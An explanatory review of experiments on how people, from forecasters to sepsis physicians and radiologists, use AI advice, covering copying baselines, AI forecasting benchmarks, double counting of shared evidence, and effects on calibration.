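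The medians also support this explanation, because wild guesses barely affect a median. Schoenegger and colleagues averaged each group's median error across questions. Without the bitcoin question, this average was 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 for the superforecasting group and 0.28 for the biased group. The biased assistant therefore reduced the average error but nearly doubled the typical one. Experts seldom guess the wrong order of magnitude in their own field, so a biased assistant would help them less and could well make them less accurate.

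The median of many independent forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, because people's errors partly cancel out. An assistant that gives everyone the same number could remove that benefit, so the team also compared the groups' median forecasts. Across all six questions, the biased group had the most accurate medians and the superforecasting group was about level with the control group, but without the bitcoin question the biased group had the least accurate. The team concluded that AI help did not consistently make the group forecast less accurate. However, this comparison doesn't measure the diversity of opinion within each group, because the median would stay accurate if everyone copied the same accurate number.

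Schoenegger and colleagues also expected weaker forecasters to gain more, as weaker customer-support agents and other workers had in earlier studies. The estimated difference between the stronger and weaker halves of the sample was almost exactly zero, but the test was not very sensitive. The team measured skill with three short questions, asking participants for their own probability and their guess of other people's average, and those who scored well were not significantly better at the main task. The margin of error on the difference was about 0.12 either way, more than half the size of the assistant's average benefit.

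For a study of belief change, the main omission is that the experiment did not record participants' forecasts before they used the assistant. Participants gave one forecast each, with the assistant already open, so the results show that access to an assistant improved accuracy on average, but not who changed their mind or by how much.

### The copying baseline

The copying baseline is the score a person would get by adopting the AI's answer every time. Suppose an expert forecasts many events that each have an 80% chance of happening. Without the AI, the expert has no idea and answers 0.5. The AI's forecast is 0.8. The table gives the expected Brier score, where lower is better, for four ways of using that advice.

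| What the expert does | Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Improvement over working alone | Improvement over copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Splits the difference | 0.65 | 0.1825 | 0.0675 | −0.0225 |
| Copies the AI | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Adds knowledge of their own | 0.95 or 0.65 | 0.1375 | 0.1125 | 0.0225 |

The expert in the last row can distinguish two equally common kinds of event, one with a 95% chance of happening and the other with a 65% chance, while the AI gives both the same probability. Only this expert improves on the AI's forecasts. The expert who copies the AI cuts their Brier score by 36% but only matches the AI. The expert who averages their forecast with the AI's also improves a good deal, but is less accurate than the AI alone. All three would count as successes in a study that compares people with and without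 the assistant.

An experiment in Auckland in 2023 allows this comparison with real people. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked 223 volunteers from a university's pool to predict 24 results from a large study of how people react to men and women who express anger at work. Everyone made initial predictions, then some revised them using a GPT-4 chatbot and the rest using an internet search.

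The median participant's average squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23 with the chatbot and from 0.30 to 0.28 with the search. Only the improvement with the chatbot was statistically significant, and the difference between the two improvements was not. When Lippert and colleagues gave GPT-4 the whole task directly 50 times, its median error was 0.09, as good as that of 119 researchers who had made the same predictions. Participants who copied one of those answers would have reduced their error by about 0.18, while the actual users reduced theirs by about 0.04. But participants who asked the chatbot about a few results at a time may not have received equally good answers, so it is uncertain how much copying would have reduced their error. To calculate this, researchers would need to record what the AI told each person.

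This shortfall is common. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. The combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger, but better than the human alone by 0.46 when the human was stronger. Users may not be entirely to blame, because simply combining human and model forecasts can fail too. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports on a tournament in which people and models predicted the success of new ventures, and no pairing of a human's forecasts with a model's beat the best model alone.

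One reason is that people and AI tend to make the same mistakes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse someone who knows how good their own estimates are but not how good the AI's are. If this person wants a rule for using the AI that is sure not to hurt on average and might help, the two sets of errors must satisfy

γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's estimates that is error).

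Here γ is the highest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's (how much they vary together), and δ is the lowest possible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth. If the errors are unrelated or tend to offset each other, any AI that is certain to carry some information about the truth meets the condition. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the condition is harder to meet for better experts. γ can be as high as 0.8δ for someone whose estimates are four-fifths error, but only 0.2δ for someone whose estimates are one-fifth error.

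Byun and Wilder found that human and AI errors were positively correlated in data from forecasting and social science. Asking the model to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Their condition is strict because it requires a guarantee at every level of AI quality that the person considers possible. An expert with a good record of the AI's past accuracy can benefit from any new information the AI provides.

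### AI forecasters in 2026

In 2023, copying GPT-4's forecasts of world events was a poor strategy. Schoenegger and colleagues cite an earlier tournament in which GPT-4's forecasts were significantly less accurate than the median human forecast. AI has since caught up with the best human forecasters on standard questions, which ask whether something will happen by a certain date or what value a quantity will have.

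- Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20.
- The Metaculus Cup is open to people and machines. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, noted that on 20 August an AI was leading the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Cup, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).
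- ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and that one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets.

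Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that ForecastBench compares the latest AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the point is fair, and the institute lists the same problem among its caveats. The problem doesn't apply to the Metaculus comparison, where both sides answer at the same time.

Which AI a person copies still matters. According to Wilson, a team of all 274 AI systems in the summer comparison trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, while the ten best were level with them. The leaders are mostly specialised systems that search for evidence and combine many forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems.

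ForecastBench also has a copying baseline of its own, because it shows forecasters the current market price for each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, calculated that a forecaster who submitted this price unchanged would score 70.9 on the benchmark's scale, where higher is better. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than that. The benchmark's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so the price improved their forecasts enormously and they would still have done better to copy it. The superforecasters and Cassi's system were about five points above the line. (The analysis gives more prominence to another figure, that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, but this uses a price ten days newer than the one in the forecasters' instructions.)

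When experts were more accurate than AI, copying its forecasts would have made their scores worse. An expert who improved with an assistant must have been choosing when to follow it, which takes some understanding of the question. Once the AI is more accurate than the expert, the expert can improve by copying its forecast without reading the reasoning. Copying may be entirely reasonable for someone with good evidence that the AI forecasts well, but their better score is no longer evidence that they understand the question better. This matters because a researcher choosing between two experiments needs some understanding of what each would lead to.

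Schoenegger and colleagues expected something like this. They warned that the benefits of combining people and AI in forecasting might be as temporary as they were in chess, where a human partner could help a machine win between roughly 1994 and 2004, before machines became much stronger.

### Scoring forecasts about choices

Research decisions often depend on conditional forecasts, such as how likely a drug is to win approval if a team runs a larger trial. These are harder to score because they can't be checked if the condition is never met. Even when it is met, the result may not show whether the choice makes a difference, which is what the decision-maker wants to know.

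Suppose half of all laboratories are rich and half are poor. Rich ones succeed 60% of the time and poor ones 20%, whatever method they use. A costly new method has no effect on success, but 80% of the rich laboratories adopt it and only 20% of the poor ones do. Among laboratories that adopt it, the success rate is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%.

Among laboratories that do not use the method, the success rate is 28%. A forecaster who gives this rate and the rate among laboratories that use the method has answered both conditional questions perfectly. Yet the success rate would be 40% whether every laboratory had to use the method or none could. A laboratory deciding whether to buy the method needs this causal forecast, but nobody can score that forecast from observation alone, because nobody sees the same laboratory both with and without the method. Randomised trials solve the problem for choices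 that many people face, but they offer little help with a one-off decision.

The Forecasting Research Institute's solution is to use simulated worlds that it can rerun. Its first version used Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which several societies found cities, develop technology and fight. For *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) saved each game at turn 60 and wrote a report on its state, which is all that a forecaster sees. They then copied the saved game, changed one thing, such as giving a society 500 gold or switching its government to a republic, and continued playing. The forecaster predicts what will happen given that change. The two copies differ only in that change at the start, so no hidden difference like the laboratories' wealth can bias the comparison.

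A single continuation still depends on luck. In November 2026, Lee, Merrill and colleagues replayed each saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers in a larger study, also titled *ForecastBench-Sim*. The share of replays in which an event happens closely estimates its true probability, q, so the researchers could score a forecast f by (f − q)² instead of against a single outcome.

Replays also show how far a forecaster ought to update. The team asked 24 AI models for a probability in Freeciv, told them one true fact about the following turns, and asked again. When the fact should have moved the probability by more than five percentage points, the models' forecasts moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved by the wrong amount, so on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. The average error after the update was 0.119. It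 would have been 0.015 for a forecaster who started from the true probability and ignored the new fact, so much of the models' error came from poor starting forecasts.

For causal questions, Lee and colleagues used a disease simulator with 5,000 people per region. The models predicted how many people would catch the disease if a quarter, half or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models in that comparison beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better. But on the same outbreaks without a vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat textbook epidemic equations that used nothing but the report.

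Some of the error in these tests is unavoidable, because the replays start from the complete state of the simulated world and the forecaster sees only a summary. Skill at predicting a game is also not the same as skill at predicting a drug trial. The models' rankings in the simulations agreed closely with their rankings on Metaculus (a correlation of 0.90) but much less closely with those on ForecastBench (0.37). Alexander defends the method more modestly, arguing that even if games are easier to predict than the world, causal questions may be harder than plain ones by a similar amount in both.

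The same approach could test people who use an AI assistant. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, proposed a similar test in 2017, in which human forecasters would read reports of computer-played *Civilization* games. An investigator could record each person's credence before and after they consult the AI, then compare the update with the one the replays support. Scoring the AI's own forecasts on the same worlds would be an easy way to add the copying baseline. The main obstacle may be finding people with any expertise in the simulated world. In a small pilot for the June study, ten people answered 24 questions about Freeciv, and their average forecast was about as accurate as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

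## Clinicians given AI advice

Physicians are useful subjects because they have spent years learning to read scans and choose treatments, and a panel of specialists can grade their answers. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested how AI advice affected the decisions of 228 critical care physicians in the United States on sepsis cases. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. Physicians treat the collapse with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Both carry risks, and too much fluid can make it harder for a patient to breathe.

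### Three kinds of advice on sepsis

The team wrote six short case histories based on real patients who were difficult to treat. One was about a 71-year-old man with heart failure who was in shock, had already received three litres of fluid in a day and needed increasing help with breathing. Physicians chose a plan for the next four hours from 14 to 16 options, most of them on a grid with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. Each physician decided four randomly selected cases and could then do the other two.

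For each case, the AI system found the 100 most similar patient records and calculated how often those patients had died under each treatment. These death rates can mislead because physicians tend to treat less ill patients less aggressively. The system compared similarly ill patients, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. In the records of 6,928 other patients, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original physicians' decisions, but this advantage disappeared for patients with many abnormal signs or several very different plausible treatments.

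Sivaraman and colleagues randomly assigned each physician to one kind of advice:

- "Recommended Treatment" showed the one treatment with the lowest death rate.
- "Options to Consider" showed two or three treatments with low death rates.
- "Options to Avoid" showed one to three treatments with the highest death rates.

Every physician also decided one randomly chosen case without advice. To measure the quality of the decisions, five specialists who had not seen the AI's output rated every option from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A decision counted as optimal if no other option for that patient had a higher rating, so an optimal decision could be rated as low as 5.

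| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The last column comes from a simulation. Where the advice allowed several plans, the team sampled from the plans unaided physicians had chosen that were consistent with the advice. A single recommendation is either optimal or not, so 31.8% implies that the recommended treatment was optimal in about two of the six cases.

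Physicians who saw a recommended treatment beat this copying baseline by more than 24 percentage points, but unaided physicians also beat it by 15 points. The nine-point gap between the two groups is a better test of the advice, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The only significant difference between any two conditions was between Recommended Treatment and Options to Avoid (p = 0.002). Even that difference was barely significant in the preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point scale (p = 0.049).

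The unaided decisions may also differ from those of physicians who have never used the AI, because the unaided case came at a random point and most physicians had already seen advice on another patient. One participant reported spending more time on the cases "since I felt like someone else was watching over me", and that extra care could have carried over to the unaided case. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that randomising advice case by case can give biased results when earlier advice changes later decisions. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with this problem.

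### Moving part of the way towards poor advice

Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation chose that plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. The increase did not differ significantly between cases with good advice and cases with poor advice.

The difference appeared in the adjacent plans, which matched the recommendation on either fluids or vasopressors and differed by one step on the other. The share of physicians choosing an adjacent plan fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. The rise alone was not significant (p = 0.09), but the contrast between the two changes was. In the cases with poor advice, adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further from the recommendation.

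One patient, for example, was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. The share of physicians who chose to start a vasopressor only if fluids failed was 24 percentage points higher among those who saw the AI's recommendation than among unaided physicians. The AI could not have suggested this plan, because its treatment list had no conditional options.

Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". They think a surprising recommendation made physicians reassess the patient and then adjust the advice into a better plan. Some of the physicians' comments support this, but poor advice may simply have pulled physicians part of the way towards it, and in these few cases the best plans happened to be next to the recommended one. If the best plan had been in the opposite direction, the same pull would have made their decisions worse.

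The study can't separate these explanations. No physician decided the same case both with and without advice, and the team added this analysis after collecting the data. Asking each physician for a plan before showing the advice would show whether those who moved towards it had started with worse plans. A larger set of cases could include some in which moving towards the advice was harmful.

Physicians showed less sign of adaptation with the other two kinds of advice. When Options to Consider listed only poor plans, the share of physicians choosing one of them rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. When Options to Avoid wrongly listed a good plan, the share choosing a listed plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

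### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. To measure either, researchers need to know what people thought before they saw the advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each, then showed them an AI's answers with sources and let them revise their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though there was no control group. The most informative cases are those in which only the physician or only the AI was right.

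| Before the advice | Cases | What the physicians did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right | 171 | Adopted the AI's answer in 110 and rejected it in 61 (36% under-reliance) |
| Physician right, AI wrong | 48 | Kept their own answer in 31 and gave it up in 17 (35% over-reliance) |

The physicians gained overall because they had many more chances to correct a mistake than to make a new one. Suppose they had responded in the same way to a weaker AI that was right in 50 cases where they were wrong, and wrong in 91 where they were right. They would have corrected about 32 of their mistakes, rejected the AI's correct answer in the other 18 or so, and changed about 32 right answers to wrong ones. The AI would have changed about 64 answers without changing their average accuracy, so an evaluator who looked only at the average might conclude that they had ignored it.

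Attempts to stop clinicians from rejecting correct AI advice can lead them to accept more wrong advice, and vice versa. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each source supported the AI's answer. When physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% of the time if they did not. When physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the AI's answer and in 23 of 25 if they did not. These figures don't show that the sources caused the changes, because physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it.

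Over-reliance can be much worse when an AI has a good record. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

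Under these definitions, appropriate reliance depends on whether the advice was correct, not on whether the change of mind was warranted. To assess whether people gave the advice the right weight, researchers have to measure credences and compare them with a benchmark.

### Radiologists compared with a Bayesian

In a radiology experiment first published in 2023, Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 patients and state the probability of each condition on a slider. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, the probabilities given by an AI trained only on X-rays, or both. Some radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the AI, either in sessions at least two weeks apart or by reading every case unaided first. This gave the team a prior and a posterior from the same radiologist for the same case.

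The study measured accuracy against the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did use its predictions, which reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. But their average accuracy stayed about the same, because they did better when the AI gave a condition a low probability and worse when it gave an intermediate one.

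Someone who combines evidence correctly should not, on average, be harmed by more of it. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a Bayesian, using odds instead of probabilities. Odds are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. A likelihood ratio says how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if the condition is present than if it is absent, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum:

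log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(own odds).

A Bayesian sets both b and d to 1 and calculates the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction given their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues identified two departures from this benchmark. "Automation neglect" means giving the AI's prediction too little weight relative to one's own reading, so b is smaller than d. "Signal dependence neglect" means treating the AI's prediction as independent of one's own reading, although both are based on the same X-ray.

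The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers included both errors, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. Estimating these weights required assuming that the probabilities radiologists gave on sliders captured all the information their reading shared with the AI's. If the probabilities missed some of it, the estimated weights could be wrong.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose half of a group of patients have a condition, so the odds start at 1 to 1. Three independent pieces of evidence suggest that a particular patient has it.

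| Evidence | Who has it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A shadow on the X-ray | Radiologist and AI | 4 |
| A cough in the clinical history | Radiologist only | 2 |
| A faint pattern on the X-ray | AI only | 1.5 |

The radiologist's own odds are 4 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%. The AI's are 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, or 86%. Counting each piece of evidence once gives

4 × 2 × 1.5 = 12 to 1, or 92%.

A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence instead multiplies the two sets of odds:

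8 × 6 = 48 to 1, or 98%.

The radiologist multiplied the odds by 6, which counts the shadow twice. The AI's only new evidence was the faint pattern, which should have multiplied the odds by 1.5. In this case the radiologist would have been closer to the correct probability without the AI.

Giving the AI too little weight can partly undo this mistake. If the radiologist has d = 1 but b = 0.26, the final odds are 8 × 6^0.26, or about 12.7 to 1, which is 93% and almost exactly right. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that too little trust can protect people who double-count. Teaching such people to trust a good AI more could therefore make them less accurate unless they also learn to allow for the overlap.

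When double counting moves a radiologist in the wrong direction, low trust in the AI makes the move smaller but does not reverse it. Suppose that only one patient in ten has the condition, so the odds start at 1 to 9, and that the AI's private clue counts against the condition, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5. The radiologist's own odds are 8 to 9, or 47%. The AI's are 1 × 4 × 0.5 = 2 to 9, or 18%. All the evidence together gives 4 to 9, or 31%, so the radiologist should become less worried. But the AI's 18% is higher than the 10% base rate, so a radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence becomes more worried and moves to 16 to 9, or 64%. With b at 0.26, the radiologist still moves in the wrong direction, but only to about 52%.

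Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' assessments by how double counting would affect them. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict of 1 or 0. The average error was 0.22.

| Effect of double counting on the update | Share of assessments | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than it should be | 25.1% | −0.095 |
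| Right direction, but too large | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The three changes, weighted by their shares, come to about +0.002. The average effect was close to zero because large improvements in a quarter of the assessments cancelled out smaller losses in the rest. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it would usually be better to give a case to either the AI or the radiologist alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

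How much overlap does it take for an AI to do harm on average? *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers someone who estimates a quantity and gives the AI full weight but ignores the overlap. Their average squared error is

1/T + 2λτ/T².

Here τ measures how informative the AI is, T is the sum of τ and the informativeness of everything the person knows without it, and λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Working alone, the person would have an error of 1/(T − τ). The AI therefore does harm when

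λ > T / [2(T − τ)].

An AI that is half as informative as what a person already knows makes their estimates worse if they already have more than three quarters of its evidence. An AI whose evidence overlaps less with theirs could help them more than a slightly more accurate one that repeats what they know.

### What later studies found

Double counting is a plausible explanation for the radiologists' mistakes, but later work gives some reason to doubt the formula behind it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to estimate from photographs the probability that someone was over 21. After each estimate, participants saw only whether an AI rated the person more likely to be over or under 21, and could then revise their answer. If everyone multiplies their odds by the same number, people who are nearly certain should change their estimates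 least. With a likelihood ratio of 3, an estimate of 5% rises to 14%, while one of 50% rises to 75%.

The participants did the opposite. They moved most when the AI contradicted a view they held with near certainty, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. A simpler rule predicted their answers better. Under this rule, people who disagree with the AI move part of the way towards the nearest credence that agrees with it, and people who already agree stay where they are. Dropping the assumption that people ignore the overlap did not fix the odds formula. But these were ordinary people responding to a short verbal recommendation, whereas the radiologists saw probabilities and judged cases in their own profession. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using one formula everywhere than against the finding about radiologists.

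The finding that people give an AI too little weight has more support. Kong and colleagues analysed 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a language model, and estimated that they gave it about a quarter of the weight that a Bayesian would. The model still raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, so people can benefit greatly from a model even when they give it too little weight. Kong and colleagues could not estimate precisely how well these people allowed for overlap, because the data contained little of it.

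Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the radiology data, using 15 findings per X-ray. Accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own tended to gain more. Among radiologists of similar skill, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy also tended to gain more. These are associations, so they do not show that improving a radiologist's calibration would increase the benefit.

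Trials with language models have had mixed results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve these physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement, and other recent work suggests that physicians may benefit more if they are trained to use AI or if the AI is part of a workflow designed for collaboration.

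Reliance also changes over months of real use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have checked less carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but it is an imprecise measure of diagnostic accuracy. Where radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not reported, follow-up scans provide a partial check. In 54% of those done within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment may have dissolved some of the clots.

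## Calibration before, during and after use of an AI

Measuring a clinician's calibration requires a long record of stated probabilities, because nobody can tell from a single case whether the clinician's confidence was justified. This is true even when an investigator can check whether the clinician was right to accept a piece of advice. Finding out how an AI affects calibration requires records from before, during and after its use.

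### Keeping a calibration record

The usual method is to sort forecasts into groups by stated probability, such as 0–20% and 20–40%, and compare the average forecast in each group with the share of events that happened. A standard decomposition of the Brier score separates calibration from the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones:

average Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

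Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecasts in a group and how often the events in that group happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it is high when someone separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

Suppose half of 100 events happen. A forecaster says 90% for 50 of them, of which 35 happen, and 10% for the other 50, of which 15 happen. The calibration error and the resolution are both 0.2² = 0.04, and the uncertainty is 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.25. Someone who says 50% every time gets the same score. If the forecaster had said 70% and 30% instead, the score would have been 0.21. An assistant could produce that whole improvement by making the forecaster less confident, without teaching them anything about the events.

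Small improvements are hard to detect. If someone makes 100 independent forecasts at 80% and is perfectly calibrated, the share that comes true has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or four percentage points, so anything from 72% to 88% would be unremarkable. Now suppose that 75% of an expert's 80% forecasts come true without a tool and 80% with it. With 100 forecasts of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about six points, which is more than the improvement itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% level, the expert would need about 1,100 such forecasts with the tool and 1,100 without it. At one a week, that would take more than 40 years.

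Chance also inflates calibration error, because squared gaps can't be negative. A perfectly calibrated person whose 100 judgements are sorted into five groups will typically show an error of about 0.01. A short record can therefore look worse than a long one even when the underlying calibration is the same.

Studies of AI systems also need many samples to detect small effects. In simulations, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that detecting a miscalibration of two percentage points took more than 10,000 samples, and that fewer than 500 could reliably detect only errors above ten points. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for signs that AI biases had spread to human forecasters. It used 179 questions and had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it observed. Most experiments on calibration therefore give many people many quick questions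 with known answers.

### An overcautious AI as a teacher

Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, asked 300 people recruited online to judge images of white blood cells. For each image, participants gave the probability that the cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They began with 40 labelled examples and then went through three phases:

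1. They judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one.
2. They judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each one instead.
3. They judged 180 with no AI and no feedback, for a chance of a $4 bonus that depended on their Brier score.

The team randomly assigned participants to see one of three versions of the same AI's predictions, which were right about 94% of the time. The original version gave conservative probabilities because the AI was trained on human judgements and reproduced a human level of doubt. For the second version, the team recalibrated these probabilities to match the AI's accuracy, which moved more than 80% of them to either at most 10% or at least 90%. The third version gave only the classification, "blast" or "non-blast".

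The table compares the first phase with the new cells in the third.

| | Conservative AI | Recalibrated AI | Classifications only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.062 → 0.068 | 0.067 → 0.067 |
| Resolution | 0.058 → 0.068 | 0.059 → 0.061 | 0.047 → 0.052 |
| Accuracy | 70.3% → 73.9% | 69.2% → 72.2% | 67.3% → 69.9% |

Only the people who saw the conservative AI became better calibrated, and their improvement was clearly larger than the change in either of the other groups. No group clearly improved more than another in resolution or accuracy. The parts of the Brier score add up to roughly 0.25 to 0.27 for each group in the first phase, so participants would have done at least as well by answering 50% every time. By the third phase, the score had improved to about 0.22 in the group that saw the conservative AI and had hardly changed in the others.

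The participants' main fault was too much certainty. In the first phase, almost half of their answers were at or beyond 10% or 90%. Hegeman and colleagues described each group's errors with a curve:

log(actual odds) = α × log(stated odds) + β.

Perfect calibration means an α of 1 and a β of 0, and an α below 1 means that people are too sure. In the conservative group, α rose from 0.29 to 0.55, so participants became less overconfident but were still much too sure. On the fitted curve, cells they rated 90% likely to be blasts were blasts about 68% of the time before they saw the AI and about 76% afterwards.

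Novices learned better from the conservative, worse-calibrated AI because its confidence was closer to what their own ability justified. A well-calibrated AI that is right 94% of the time has to be nearly certain on most images, and a novice who is right 70% of the time would be overconfident if they copied it.

The conservative group had learned to be less sure about everything, but none of the three groups seems to have learned which cells deserved more doubt. To check this, the team removed any uniform overconfidence from each person's answers and tested whether the adjusted answers had become more informative. They had, but only slightly, and about equally in all three groups. This check was exploratory and relied on comparing graphs, but it agrees with the results for resolution.

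The experiment had no group that practised without an AI, so the gains of three or four points in accuracy may have come from practice alone. Practice can't easily explain the difference in calibration between the groups, since they all practised the same amount. The experiment took about an hour, so nobody knows whether the new caution would have lasted until the next day or extended to another task.

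The result also cannot be applied directly to experts, because it depended on the participants' particular mistake. If an expert who is right 94% of the time, and reports 94% confidence, followed the conservative AI's example and reported 80% instead, their expected Brier score would worsen by 0.14², or about 0.02. That is roughly the amount the novices gained in calibration. A designer would therefore have to measure an expert's calibration before choosing a helpful display, which requires a long record that few experts have.

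A display that helps users learn may not suit the decision at hand. Hegeman and colleagues cite earlier work in which exaggerating an AI's confidence made assisted decisions more accurate, because people trusted the AI more. They do not recommend misleading anyone, and argue that users should still be able to see the AI's calibrated probability.

### When the AI's confidence makes people worse

*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that found the harmful version of the same effect. In it, 270 people guessed from basic facts about individuals whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 guesses alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was well calibrated: it was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also about 80%. Participants were right 64% of the time without help.

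The 270 participants' average confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it and stayed somewhat closer to it afterwards, although their accuracy did not change. While using the AI, 201 of them were overconfident but still less confident than the AI. Among these 201, those whose confidence was closer to the AI's were worse calibrated. Before using the AI, more accurate participants had also tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). This relationship disappeared during and after use, so someone choosing whom to trust in the group would have learned less from how confident each person sounded.

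Seeing the right answer after each guess weakened the effect. By the last stage, the gap between these participants' confidence and the AI's no longer differed significantly from the gap at the start. Researchers seldom get feedback that quickly, so they may be more susceptible than these participants were. But Li and colleagues had no group that made all 120 guesses without the AI. Most participants began less confident than the AI, so anything that raised their confidence over time would have looked like movement towards the AI's.

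### Advice of unknown reliability

AI systems often give a verdict without a probability. An experiment by Kovach and colleagues shows how credences respond to such a verdict when nobody has to be told how reliable it is. Each of the 377 participants judged whether the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21, which produced 60,252 usable pairs of priors and posteriors.

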